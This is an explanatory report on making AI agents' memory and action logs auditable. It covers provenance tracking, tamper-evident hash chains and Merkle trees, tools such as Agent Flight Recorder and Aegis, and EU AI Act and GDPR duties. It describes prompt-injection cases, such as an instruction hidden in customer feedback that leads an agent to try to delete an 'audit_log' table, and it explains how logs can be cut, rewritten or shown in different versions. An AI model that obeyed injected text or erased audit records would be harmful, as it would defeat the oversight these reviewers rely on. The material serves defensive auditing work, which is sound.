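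Labels can be wrong from the start. OpenClaw, for example, can lose track of an outside source when the agent saves a document to disk and reads it back. The firewall handles such cases by giving a tool's output the trust level of its least trusted input, even if the tool itself is trusted. Liu's system relies on matching email addresses and phone numbers to people, and if it matches an address to the wrong person, every later step repeats the mistake.

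A correct label can also mislead, for example when the manager forwards the stranger's email and the software records her as the sender. The record should therefore include raw details, such as the tool, the message identifier and the original sender's address, beside the trust level, so that a reviewer who doubts the level can work it out again.

Trust in a claim can also rise as an agent repeats it. Karunanidhi cites Yedidel Louck's argument that an attacker can make a claim look more trustworthy by passing it through the agent's own summary, getting a trusted tool to echo it, or planting several sources that appear to agree. Louck concludes that software has to permanently record a claim's origin when it first writes the claim, because evidence gathered later may come from the same attacker.

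### Keeping the links through merges and summaries

A link to the source is of little use if the next round of consolidation breaks it. Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Through Change*, describe MHG-Mem, a memory for agents that work with text and images, and prove that its links survive such updates. It stores memories as a hypergraph, a network in which a single link can join any number of items. It builds the network in four steps:

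1. The software saves each original exchange, including any images, before a model extracts anything from it.
2. A model extracts facts, and code attaches the exchange's identifier, session and date to each one.
3. A model summarises how something has changed over time, citing a fact for each value.
4. Code removes citations of facts that don't exist and links the summary to the others.

In the invoice example, a summary might read "The account for supplier invoices changed from 4471 to 2208" and cite facts 12 and 30. Fact 12 points to the exchange on 11 August, and fact 30 to the one on 3 November.

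The proof is short. Let *F*(*z*) be the set of facts that a summary *z* cites, and let *ρ*(*f*) be the saved exchange that fact *f* came from. The recorded sources of the summary are then

Src(*z*) = {*ρ*(*f*) : *f* in *F*(*z*)}.

If the summary's link contains exactly the facts in *F*(*z*), and every *ρ*(*f*) is still in the archive, following the link and then each fact's identifier returns exactly Src(*z*). Adding new facts doesn't change existing links, and when the software replaces a summary, the new one must pass the same checks, so if this property holds before an update, it holds afterwards.

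Tang and colleagues make clear that this guarantees access to the recorded sources but not the accuracy of the summary. A model selects which facts to cite. The code then checks that those facts exist and concern the right subject, but not that they support the summary. The merged history of account 4471 could pass these checks with working links to two genuine remarks about different accounts. The proof also assumes that the archive never loses an exchange.

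When MHG-Mem replaces a summary, the guarantee covers only the new one. A reviewer of the October payment needs the text the assistant had in October, so the software should keep old versions and mark them as superseded.

In a store without a hypergraph, the software can get a similar result by linking each merged entry to the entries and messages that went into it. This works better than copying all the sources into one long list, which could hold fifty messages after five merges if each merge adds ten. With a separate record for each merge, the reviewer can find the merge where "4471" first appears and read only the ten messages it added.

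### Telling a change from a repetition

Suppose the company switches to account 2208 in November, and in December the assistant reopens the old August email. The memory software has now received 4471, then 2208, then 4471. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) points out that the sequence would be the same if the company had returned to its old account, although the correct account would be different. Any rule that uses only the values and their order must get one of these cases wrong.

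Yadav tested this with 130 changes from software projects. A system whose memory replaced old values with newer ones answered 98.5% of the questions correctly. After the system reread each old statement once, this fell to 10.8%. A rule against bringing back a retired value raised it to 97.7%, but would also reject a genuine return to account 4471. Yadav works for a company that develops memory software and tested the rule on the cases that had exposed the problem, so 97.7% may be optimistic, though the ambiguity doesn't depend on these numbers.

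A revision record should include a label showing whether the source announced a change or only mentioned a value. The label has to come from a trusted system, such as the company's list of approved accounts. Otherwise an attacker could get a false value recorded as an announced change by writing "correction" at the top of an email.

### Why the originals belong in a separate archive

The source identifiers must refer to messages that still exist. If the original messages are stored only as memory entries, the next consolidation may rewrite or delete them, so it is safer to keep them in an archive that the model can't change. Detecting changes made by anyone else requires separate safeguards.

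Saving the originals before consolidation also preserves material that the model misses. If consolidation leaves out the remark that account 4471 is for travel refunds, the reviewer can still find it in the archive.

Keeping the archive apart from the current entries also helps the agent. Yadav found that adding the old value to the prompt beside the current one lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 84.6%. The agent can work from current entries by default and open the originals when it needs a detail. MHG-Mem's average score fell from 73.3% to 69.8% when Tang and colleagues removed its tool for opening the originals. They measured how well the agent answered questions, so the result doesn't show how useful the archive would be in an audit.

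Stored text takes little space. Each chat history in Karunanidhi's test has about 115,000 tokens over some 50 sessions, or roughly half a megabyte. Images, recordings and attachments take far more. Checking the records also adds little delay: in a small trial, the firewall added about 0.15 milliseconds per case.

Privacy is a more serious objection. The archive contains everything people told the assistant, including what the memory left out, and the source fields show who said it. Liu's audience lists could limit the exposure. They restrict an entry drawn from several conversations to people who were present in all of them, and the company could apply the same restriction to the source passages. An outside reviewer would then need explicit permission to open those passages, perhaps limited to the entries under investigation.

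### Entries from before recording began

If the company adds these fields in November, they won't show where an entry from August came from. The software should mark the older entry's source as unknown rather than fill in a plausible guess, which a later reviewer might take for a record.

The firewall gives entries without a source the lowest trust level, so they can't authorise any action on their own. When the agent needs such an entry for a payment, the firewall blocks the first attempt and requests confirmation. In all 50 test cases of this kind, the action went ahead after a single confirmation.

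The confirmation shows that the manager approved account 4471 in November, but not where the number came from in August. It could also complete the attack, because a manager who clicks through a dozen such requests may approve the stranger's account. Xu and colleagues didn't test users whom an attacker had tricked, or users tired of confirming. The request should therefore state that the source is unknown, and the manager should check the number against the supplier's own details.

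If the August transcripts survive, the company can run the consolidation step on them again with source recording switched on. The new entries will have sources, but they may be worded differently, and some old entries may not reappear. Before doing so, the company should save a dated copy of the old store, because it holds the entries that influenced the assistant in October.

For entries that don't reappear, a search of the transcripts may still find a message that supports them. The software should save that message in a field for support found later, not in the source field. A company can do this work in stages, starting with entries about payments, passwords and permissions and leaving entries such as the manager's time zone until last.

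## How can an outsider check that a record was not altered or cut?

Suppose the accounts assistant's software did save a write-time record in August, with email 88 as the source of the sentence about account 4471. Before the reviewer arrives in November, an employee changes "email 88" to "message 212", one of the manager's messages. A reviewer who relied on the record would blame the manager. Cryptography can expose such a change only if the company was already using it in August. In most cases, someone outside the company must also hold a small piece of data to compare with the log.

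### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a year of transcripts. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A reviewer who noted a file's hash in August can therefore compute it again in November to check whether the file has changed, without keeping a copy.

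A hash check compares exact bytes. If the software saves the same record with its fields in a different order, the hash changes and the record appears to have been tampered with. Logging software must therefore write out every record in one fixed way before hashing it.

A signer creates a digital signature with a key it keeps secret, called the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. The signature doesn't show that the data is true, and a company that holds its own private key can sign a new version at any time.

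### A chain of four entries

To protect the order of the entries as well as their content, logging software can include the hash of each entry in the next one. Write *e*ᵢ for the content of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ for its hash and *H* for the hash function. Then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *e*ᵢ).

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system for agents that builds its log this way. For the accounts assistant, such a chain might look like the example below, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

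| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August, 09:12: mail tool returns email 88 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11 August, 09:14: memory entry saved, source email 88 | 7c1e | a94f |
| 3 | 6 October, 10:02: memory entry retrieved | a94f | 3b60 |
| 4 | 6 October, 10:03: payment to account 4471 | 3b60 | e2d8 |

If the employee changes the source in entry 2 to "message 212", the hash of that entry becomes, say, 51b3. The stored hash is still a94f, so a program that recomputes the chain reports an error at entry 2. If the employee also replaces a94f with 51b3, the error moves to entry 3, which still contains a94f as the previous hash.

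An employee who can write to the whole log can also recompute entries 3 and 4. The chain then ends in a different hash, say 17fa, and every entry fits the one before it. The reviewer can detect this only by comparing the last hash with a copy made before the change. If the company had sent e2d8 to its outside accountant in October, the reviewer would see that the log no longer produces that value.

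Cutting off the end of a log is even easier, because the employee doesn't have to recompute anything. Entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain on their own, so a reviewer who received only those two would find no error and no payment. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, points out that a cut log looks the same as one that was always shorter. Its checking program therefore takes as input a last hash and an entry count that someone kept elsewhere. If the accountant's note reads "4 entries, e2d8", a log with two entries fails the check.

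Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protect logs on a machine that an attacker may take over by combining a hash chain with a key that keeps changing. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the key to compute a check value, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the current key and can't compute the earlier ones from it, so any change to an earlier entry will fail the trusted computer's check. A company that controls both computers could still alter the log undetected.

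### Proving that one entry belongs to a large log

A Merkle tree solves two problems with hash chains. To check a hash chain, a reviewer needs every entry from the one in question to the last. That is impractical for a log with a million entries, and the company may not want to hand over everyone's conversations to prove a fact about one email.

For the four entries above, the software first hashes each entry, which gives *L*₁ to *L*₄. It then hashes them in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

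*N*₁₂ = *H*(*L*₁, *L*₂), *N*₃₄ = *H*(*L*₃, *L*₄), root = *H*(*N*₁₂, *N*₃₄).

Suppose the reviewer has the root from the outside accountant. To prove that entry 2 was in the log, the company supplies that entry and two hashes, *L*₁ and *N*₃₄, but not the other three entries. The reviewer computes *L*₂ from the entry, then *N*₁₂ from *L*₁ and *L*₂, and then the root from *N*₁₂ and *N*₃₄. If the result matches the accountant's copy, entry 2 was in the log in exactly this form when the accountant received the root.

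The two hashes are an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes with SHA-256. Sending the hashes of all the entries would take about 34 million bytes.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed tree-based logs with short proofs of this kind. They also showed how to prove that a newer version of a log contains everything in an older one, unchanged. Certificate Transparency, set out in the internet specification RFC 6962 (2013), applied similar trees to the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Public logs list the certificates, and each log's operator regularly signs the current root. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates that someone obtained in the site's name without permission.

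### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of an agent's log on a scale with four levels.

| Level | How the log works | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone with write access can change any entry | Nothing, so the outsider has to trust everyone who had access |
| Append-only | The storage accepts new entries but refuses to delete or reorder old ones | Nothing from a copy of the log, so the outsider has to trust whoever runs the storage |
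| Hash-chained | Each entry includes the hash of the one before | That the entries fit together and, with an earlier hash from outside, that nobody has changed the log up to that point |
| Signed | The software signs entries or batches of entries | That the holder of a certain key signed them, without using the company's own systems |

The scale ranks techniques, but a reviewer also has to ask who controls them. A company at the highest level can still rewrite the log and sign it again if it holds its own signing key. If a company one level lower emails the latest hash to its accountant every evening, it can't change entries made before the last email without being caught. Control also matters at the second level, since *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a company's own append-only log may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the company.

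Signing each entry separately doesn't reveal deletions, because the remaining signatures stay valid. Tallam therefore requires both a signature on each record and a chain or tree that links the records.

Signing a log helps detect only changes made after the signature. If a company signs its August log in November, an employee may already have edited the source in September. Nian and colleagues found cryptographic protection in only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed, though it is beginning to appear in products. Microsoft, for example, describes a control layer for agents that keeps append-only, hash-chained logs of every tool call.

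### False entries and missing entries

A log can pass all these checks and still be wrong. If OpenAI's software had put the false tool results from the Hugging Face case into a signed hash chain, the chain would have verified, because nobody changed the results after the software recorded them.

To catch a false entry, the reviewer needs a record from someone who had no part in writing that entry. The bank's statement shows where the money went, and the mail provider may still have email 88. If the company suspects that its agents can interfere with tool results, it can also record each result at the tool's end, before the agent's software receives it.

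Missing entries are harder to deal with. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures and hash chains can't show that a company followed a rule if the company chooses which entries to submit. A payment the software never logged changes neither the signed entries nor the last hash, so every check still passes.

Proving that a violation occurred is easier than proving that none did. If an authentic record shows a payment that is missing from a complete list of the manager's approvals, she didn't approve that payment. To show that no payment went unapproved, the reviewer needs an independent record that would have revealed any unapproved payment.

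*Auditable Claims* also reports an experiment from another preprint, in which researchers left out or made up 28 log entries. The agent software's own hash chain exposed none of these changes, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. The hash chain's failure is expected, because the software that left out an entry also computed the chain. An outside log can still miss actions, since it can catch an omission only if the action passes through a point that it monitors.

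*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems with several agents, uses independent recorders for five kinds of event: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegation. Each recorder numbers the events it records. If the memory recorder's entries go from 42 to 44, the reviewer knows that entry 43 existed, even though its content is gone. The recorders keep their signing keys in protected hardware and continuously publish hashes of their logs, so the company can't simply renumber the entries to hide the gap.

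Numbering by the company's own software would be a much weaker check. The software wouldn't number an event it never recorded, and someone who removed an event could renumber the rest. Even HANSARD's numbers cover only the connections its recorders monitor, so an employee's direct edit to MEMORY.md would leave no gap in the numbering.

### Entries made after a break-in

An intruder who takes over the logging computer can make it record anything. The new entries will have correct hashes, and valid signatures too if the signing key is on the same computer. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge in the patent for their method that nobody can trust entries made after the takeover, though earlier ones remain secure.

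Regular deposits with outsiders protect earlier entries from a later break-in. If the company sends out the latest hash every hour and an intruder gets in at 14:20, the 14:00 deposit still protects everything up to 14:00, but the intruder can rewrite anything recorded after that. The reviewer has to establish when the break-in began, which may require evidence from other computers. If the intruder got in at 11:00 and nobody noticed until 14:20, the deposits at 12:00, 13:00 and 14:00 may all cover false entries.

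A deposit should also have a reliable date. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, adds a timestamp from an outside authority under the RFC 3161 standard. The authority receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. This shows that the record existed by that time, but not that the company made it when the event happened. A November timestamp on an entry about an August email would be suspicious.

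### Different logs for different reviewers

In a split view, the company shows different versions of its log to different reviewers. For example, it might show the regulator a version with email 88 as the source and the supplier's lawyers a version with message 212. Both versions would be valid chains with valid signatures, and neither reviewer could detect the other version from their own copy.

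The simplest way for reviewers to find out whether they were shown different versions of a log is to compare the latest hash and entry count they each received. Two different hashes for the same entry count mean there are two versions, and if the company signed both, it can't easily deny having produced them. But reviewers may not know about each other. Certificate Transparency relies on users exchanging signed root hashes to catch a dishonest log operator, but *NovaFabric* notes that the standard left the method of exchange to future work. Its own system instead adopts a proposal by Syta and colleagues, in which several independent witnesses sign each new root hash before anyone accepts it.

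The number of required signatures determines how many witnesses would have to cheat. Suppose there are *n* witnesses and a root needs signatures from *q* of them. Any two groups of *q* witnesses share at least 2*q* − *n* members. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting roots, so the company would need at least that many dishonest ones to get both signed. With five witnesses and four required signatures, three would have to cheat, and the company could still log normally if one witness was offline. With three witnesses and two required signatures, a single dishonest witness could be enough.

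The witnesses only have to check that each new root extends the last one they signed. They can do this without reading the entries, using the short proofs that Crosby and Wallach developed. The check doesn't show whether the entries are true or complete.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine most of these methods in one prototype for AI agents. For each action, the software saves a record with details such as the proposed tool call, any approval and the result, but not the model's reasoning. It writes the record in a fixed format and adds it to a hash chain. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree with root *M*ₜ and combines this with the value from the previous batch:

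*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁).

The software then publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger maintained by many independent computers that no single company can easily rewrite. It also publishes a link to the previous value, so a missing batch leaves a visible break. To check one event in a batch of 100, a reviewer computes a value from the event's record and seven hashes, then compares it with the published *R*ₜ.

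The encrypted content of the events is stored off the blockchain. Each event has its own key, so the company can let a reviewer read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But the software derives the keys for each batch of 100 events from one batch key, so a reviewer who obtained that key, perhaps through a court order, could read the whole batch.

In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the system added only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to plain logging, which took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. Their paper describes the increase as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but its results show that these are the totals. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the software had to prepare and sign a deposit. Most measurements used computer-generated events. In a check on 38 events from real coding agents, the increase was about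 14 microseconds.

The researchers also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table shows how often each version of the system detected the change.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
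| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, because no later entry could expose them. But the high figures in the two middle columns can apply only to someone who changes an entry without changing the stored hashes. As the four-entry example showed, someone with full control of the log can recompute the hashes, and the same is true of the Merkle trees. The last column is therefore the important one for a reviewer who suspects the company itself. Its result for second versions is convincing because it follows from the design, in which a different log has a different root that doesn't match the published one.

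The design depends on things outside the blockchain. The company has to keep the event records and give them to the reviewer, because a published hash can't restore lost content. The reviewer has to know which blockchain account belongs to the company. Otherwise the company could publish two logs from two accounts and show each to a different reviewer. Someone also has to watch for late deposits, since a company could hold one back while it edits the latest entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness isn't one of their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, or someone leaves an event out before the software closes the batch, the published hash won't reveal the omission.

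They suggest running the gateway for tool calls on protected hardware that can prove which program it runs. A reviewer could then check that the gateway ran the published version of the software, which would make the recorder harder to bypass. They haven't built this part.

Timing deposits by event count alone could also cause problems for an agent that produces few events. At one event per second, a batch of 100 closes in under two minutes. If the accounts assistant produces only 200 events a day, it would make two deposits in that time, and an intruder could rewrite up to about half a day of entries. A company with such an agent should also make deposits at fixed times.

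### Aegis

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) puts the recorder at a gate that tool calls have to pass through. (This Aegis is not Karunanidhi's memory product of the same name.) When the agent's model requests a tool, Aegis pauses the agent, scans the request for signs of danger and checks it against the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It signs a record of each decision with the agent's own key and links the record to the previous one in a hash chain.

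Such a gate can protect the records as well as produce them. In one of the paper's examples, someone hides an instruction in customer feedback, and the agent responds with a database command that would delete a table named "audit_log". The gate can stop the command before it runs, whereas a passive recorder would only log it after the agent had sent it. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own test set and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls.

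The gate added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local installation, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of the calls. Both delays are short compared with the second or more that a model typically needs to respond. The paper lists the measured steps as extracting the request, sending it to the gate and back, classifying it and checking the rules. Signing and chaining aren't on the list, so the measurement doesn't show how much time it takes to make records tamper-evident. The Flight Recorder results suggest that chaining would add very little.

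Nian and colleagues put Aegis, which they developed themselves, at the highest of their four levels, and they acknowledge that independent tests would make their case stronger. The rating also assumes that the gate is honest. Yuan and colleagues treat the model as untrusted, but they trust the gate and the software that forwards calls to it. If the company runs the gate and controls the keys, it could sign a rewritten log, so a reviewer would still want the latest hash from an outsider. The software also doesn't protect against calls that bypass it. If the agent could reach the payment system directly, an October payment might not be in the log.

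### Does a public blockchain add anything?

A blockchain is one way to deposit a hash where the company can't change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare it with a signed summary, a public log like those of Certificate Transparency, and a timestamping authority. Those three require the parties to agree in advance on whose key or service to trust. The researchers argue that a blockchain lets strangers check the record later without such an agreement, and that the published hash survives even if the company goes out of business.

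This advantage is real but limited, because the reviewer still needs to know the company's account on the blockchain and still needs the company, or someone with a copy, to supply the records. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that a public log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They didn't test the alternatives, so their results don't show that a blockchain detects more tampering than a hash held by an honest accountant. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, which also proposes a blockchain, says that other methods may offer similar protection to people willing to trust different parties.

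Cost isn't a strong argument either way. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, publishing 1,000 deposits for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the lower rate, one deposit an hour would cost about $20 a year. The company would also have to manage another key and keep the deposits going when the network is unavailable.

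For the accounts assistant, a few independent witnesses would probably be enough. The company could send the latest hash and entry count every hour to its outside accountant, its insurer and a timestamping service. To hide a change, the company would have to persuade all three to alter or lose their copies, because the reviewer could detect the change from a single unaltered copy. The witnesses should not depend on the company or on each other, since three services run by the same cloud provider would give little more protection than one.

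A blockchain makes more sense when nobody can say in advance who will need to check the log. If the assistant exchanges instructions with agents from hundreds of suppliers in different countries, a dispute could involve any of them, and a supplier may not accept the company's accountant as neutral. Publishing the log's hash on a blockchain lets all of them check the log against the same value. They would still need the bank's records to find out whether the log left out a payment.

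## Which records must be kept, and which must be deleted?

A hash held by an outside accountant can reveal that a log was changed, but it can't restore a log that was deleted. Whether the August records still exist when a reviewer arrives in November depends on the law, the company's contracts and its storage budget. The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for at least six months, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to have data about them erased.

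### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. They apply to providers, the companies that develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, and to deployers, the companies that use the system in their work. The law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, divides high-risk systems into stand-alone systems for areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and systems built into products such as medical devices. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a system in one of these areas isn't automatically high-risk.

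Paying suppliers isn't one of the listed areas, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the accounts assistant. They could well apply to an assistant that stored details about job applicants and ranked them for a recruiter, even if it ran on the same memory software.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
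| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| Article 21 | Provider | Give national authorities access to the logs on request |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for the same period |
| Article 26(12) | Deployer | Cooperate with the authorities |

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes the events to record by their purpose. The log must help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help providers and deployers monitor it once it is in use. Only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data have a list of required fields: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems must decide for themselves which events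 are relevant.

Articles 12 and 26 don't mention agent memory, the provenance of stored information or protection against tampering. A provider could argue that logging every tool call is enough. A regulator could reply that saving a memory entry is also a relevant event, because the entry can cause harm months later. Even if the regulator won that argument, the log might show only that the agent saved an entry, not which message the entry came from.

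Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that the Act doesn't define a format for the log of an agent's session. They work for JFrog, which sells software for managing such records, but the text of the two articles confirms this. They also found no such format in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act or the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The AI verification standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, is more specific, requiring audit logs that show who approved a security-critical action, when, with what parameters and with what outcome.

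Legal scholars and engineers disagree with the minimal reading of Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy the article when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still not show that anyone could have overseen the system, which Article 14 requires separately. The second view fits the wording of Article 12 better, so a company could comply with that article and still leave a reviewer unable to explain a memory entry.

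### The duties have not started yet

These provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to White & Case, the delay is meant to let businesses prepare for technical standards that are still being developed.

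The delay also covers Article 21, which lets authorities obtain logs. If a recruiter's AI assistant acts on a false memory in October 2026, the company may have kept no logs without breaching these articles.

### Six months can be too short for a memory

A six-month minimum works well for systems whose mistakes surface soon after their cause, but agent memory can cause harm much later. Suppose the accounts assistant saves the entry about account 4471 on 11 August, and the company deletes every log after exactly six months. On 11 February, the company deletes the log of how the assistant saved the entry. If the assistant first uses the entry on 1 March, a reviewer will have a full record of the payment but no record of where the instruction came from.

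The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that a system with memory needs a longer one. A sensible rule would be to keep the record of a memory entry's creation for as long as the agent can retrieve the entry, and for six months afterwards. The articles don't state this explicitly, so a company that wants an auditable agent would have to adopt the rule itself.

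Each company also has to keep only the logs under its own control. One company may sell the assistant, another may use it, a third may host the model and a fourth may store the memories. If the last two are neither providers nor deployers of the high-risk system, the duties in Articles 19 and 26 don't apply to them, and the seller would need contracts to obtain their logs. Someone would then have to combine logs with different clocks and identifiers into a single account, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes as a common problem when several agents work together.

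### A duty to be audited is not a right to see the records

A law can require a company to undergo an audit without giving the auditor access to the company's raw records. An auditor could interview staff, read the company's policies, check a summary of its incidents and sign a report without reading any transcripts. Such an audit might establish that the company has a rule against storing payment details from strangers, but not whether the assistant followed that rule in August.

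The AI Act gives access rights to public authorities. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), Article 21 requires providers to give national authorities documents that demonstrate compliance and access to automatically generated logs, and requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, gives no access to researchers, hired auditors or suppliers who lost money. To get access, they need a contract, a court order or an invitation.

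METR worked at OpenAI by invitation and used transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It found the gaps in the transcripts only by comparing them with the message board. An auditor negotiating a contract should therefore ask to choose which records to review, and to receive a second record of the same events to check them against.

An authority with a legal right to the logs might still not receive the memory store. A memory entry is text that the agent keeps for later use, and a company could argue that it is not an automatically generated log. A careful request would list the current store, its earlier versions, the transcripts and the saved prompts separately.

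The finance manager could also seek some of the material under the GDPR's right of access, which covers the personal data a company holds about her. That data might include her messages and any memory entries about her. The supplier couldn't use this right if it is a company, because the GDPR protects only living people.

### How records disappear in practice

The company that hosts the model may have the only complete copy of the prompt, but it keeps that copy only for a short time. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a security blog post, reports that OpenAI's published default retention period for its API is 30 days. If a customer has zero-retention terms, the provider keeps no copy for a reviewer to request. Customers often choose these terms to protect privacy, but their own logs must then contain everything a reviewer needs.

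Under OpenAI's default 30-day retention period, its copy of the call that created the entry on 11 August would expire on 10 September, and its copy of the call that led to the payment on 6 October would expire on 5 November. A reviewer who arrived in late November would be too late to obtain either copy.

Darinor recommends that the software around the model save the full prompt just before each call, in storage the company controls. The agent's software should be able to add to this storage but not read, change or delete anything in it. If space is short, the company can save a hash of every prompt and keep the full text of only the parts hardest to reconstruct, especially memory entries and search results.

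Cost is often an obstacle to such plans. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reports a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, of 450 senior IT leaders at large companies. Half the organisations dropped or never collected an average of 86% of their logs. Two-thirds said their approach to managing logs cost more than it was worth. The people who cut logs were often not on the teams that would need them for an investigation.

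Dynatrace has a commercial interest in the problem, and the figure measures the volume of logs, so much of the discarded material may have been repetitive. But deletion especially harms investigations of memory, which need records from at least two sessions. If a company kept a random 14% of its sessions, the chance that both the August and October sessions survived would be 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2%. Real companies don't delete at random, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

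Some companies also believe they have logs that don't exist. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue says that clients have searched for three days before reporting that they couldn't find the logs or had never stored them. In her experience, firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to be lost first. These could show that an employee's computer contacted a model on a certain day, even if the employee used an unapproved assistant.

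A reviewer should therefore first ask for automatic deletion to stop, starting with the records that expire soonest. For an assistant like OpenClaw, those are the runtime logs, which the software can delete after 24 hours. The provider's copies come next, then the memory store (before the agent rewrites it), then the transcripts. Article 26 requires deployers to report serious incidents immediately, but it doesn't require them to suspend routine deletion.

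### When someone asks for erasure

Suppose one of the company's suppliers is a freelance designer, and the assistant has stored her name, bank details and a remark about her illness. She asks the company to erase them. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand this in several situations, such as when the company no longer needs the data. The company can keep any data it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim.

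Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The GDPR's right to erasure, in turn, has an exception for legal obligations, which would include keeping logs under the AI Act. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a baseline for setting retention periods. The most likely reading is that a company may keep a required log for six months but needs a separate reason to keep personal data in it any longer. A regulator or a court will probably have to decide the exact boundary.

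The AI Act's logging duty doesn't apply until December 2027, so a company can't cite it to refuse erasure before then. It would need another ground, such as an accounting law that covers the invoice or a dispute over the payment. Neither would obviously justify keeping the remark about the designer's illness. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case reports that these were still under negotiation after the AI Omnibus took effect.

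The retention duty and the right to erasure may also cover different records. If a memory entry isn't a log, Articles 19 and 26 don't require the company to keep it, but the designer can still ask the company to erase it. The company might then have to delete the entry but keep a log showing that the assistant saved something about her.

### Deleting the conversation may leave the memory

Consolidation creates new copies of personal data, so deleting the original conversation may not be enough. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by researchers at the software company Workday, measured how much data remains after the conversation is deleted.

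The researchers planted artificial secrets in long chat histories, each worded as a private session token such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829". There were about 5.6 billion possible values, so a model was very unlikely to guess the right one. The memory software stored the conversations either as the original messages or as a list of key facts written by a model. They then deleted the secret in different ways and questioned the agent, including with prompts designed to trick it into revealing its memory. The table shows how often the agent still repeated the secret exactly.

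| What the researchers deleted | Original messages, Gemma 3 12B | Key facts, Gemma 3 12B | Key facts, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% | 20% |
| The secret in the original messages only | 0% | 21% | 22% |
| The secret in the originals and derived copies | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original conversations had no measurable effect on the secrets in the derived entries. The figure of about 20% is low because the summarising model had usually left the secret out to begin with.

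A larger share of ordinary personal facts probably survives. Storing key facts instead of original messages cut recovery of secrets by about 60%, but lowered the agent's success at answering questions about the user by only about five percentage points. Consolidation tends to keep useful facts, and an illness or a home address looks more useful than a random code.

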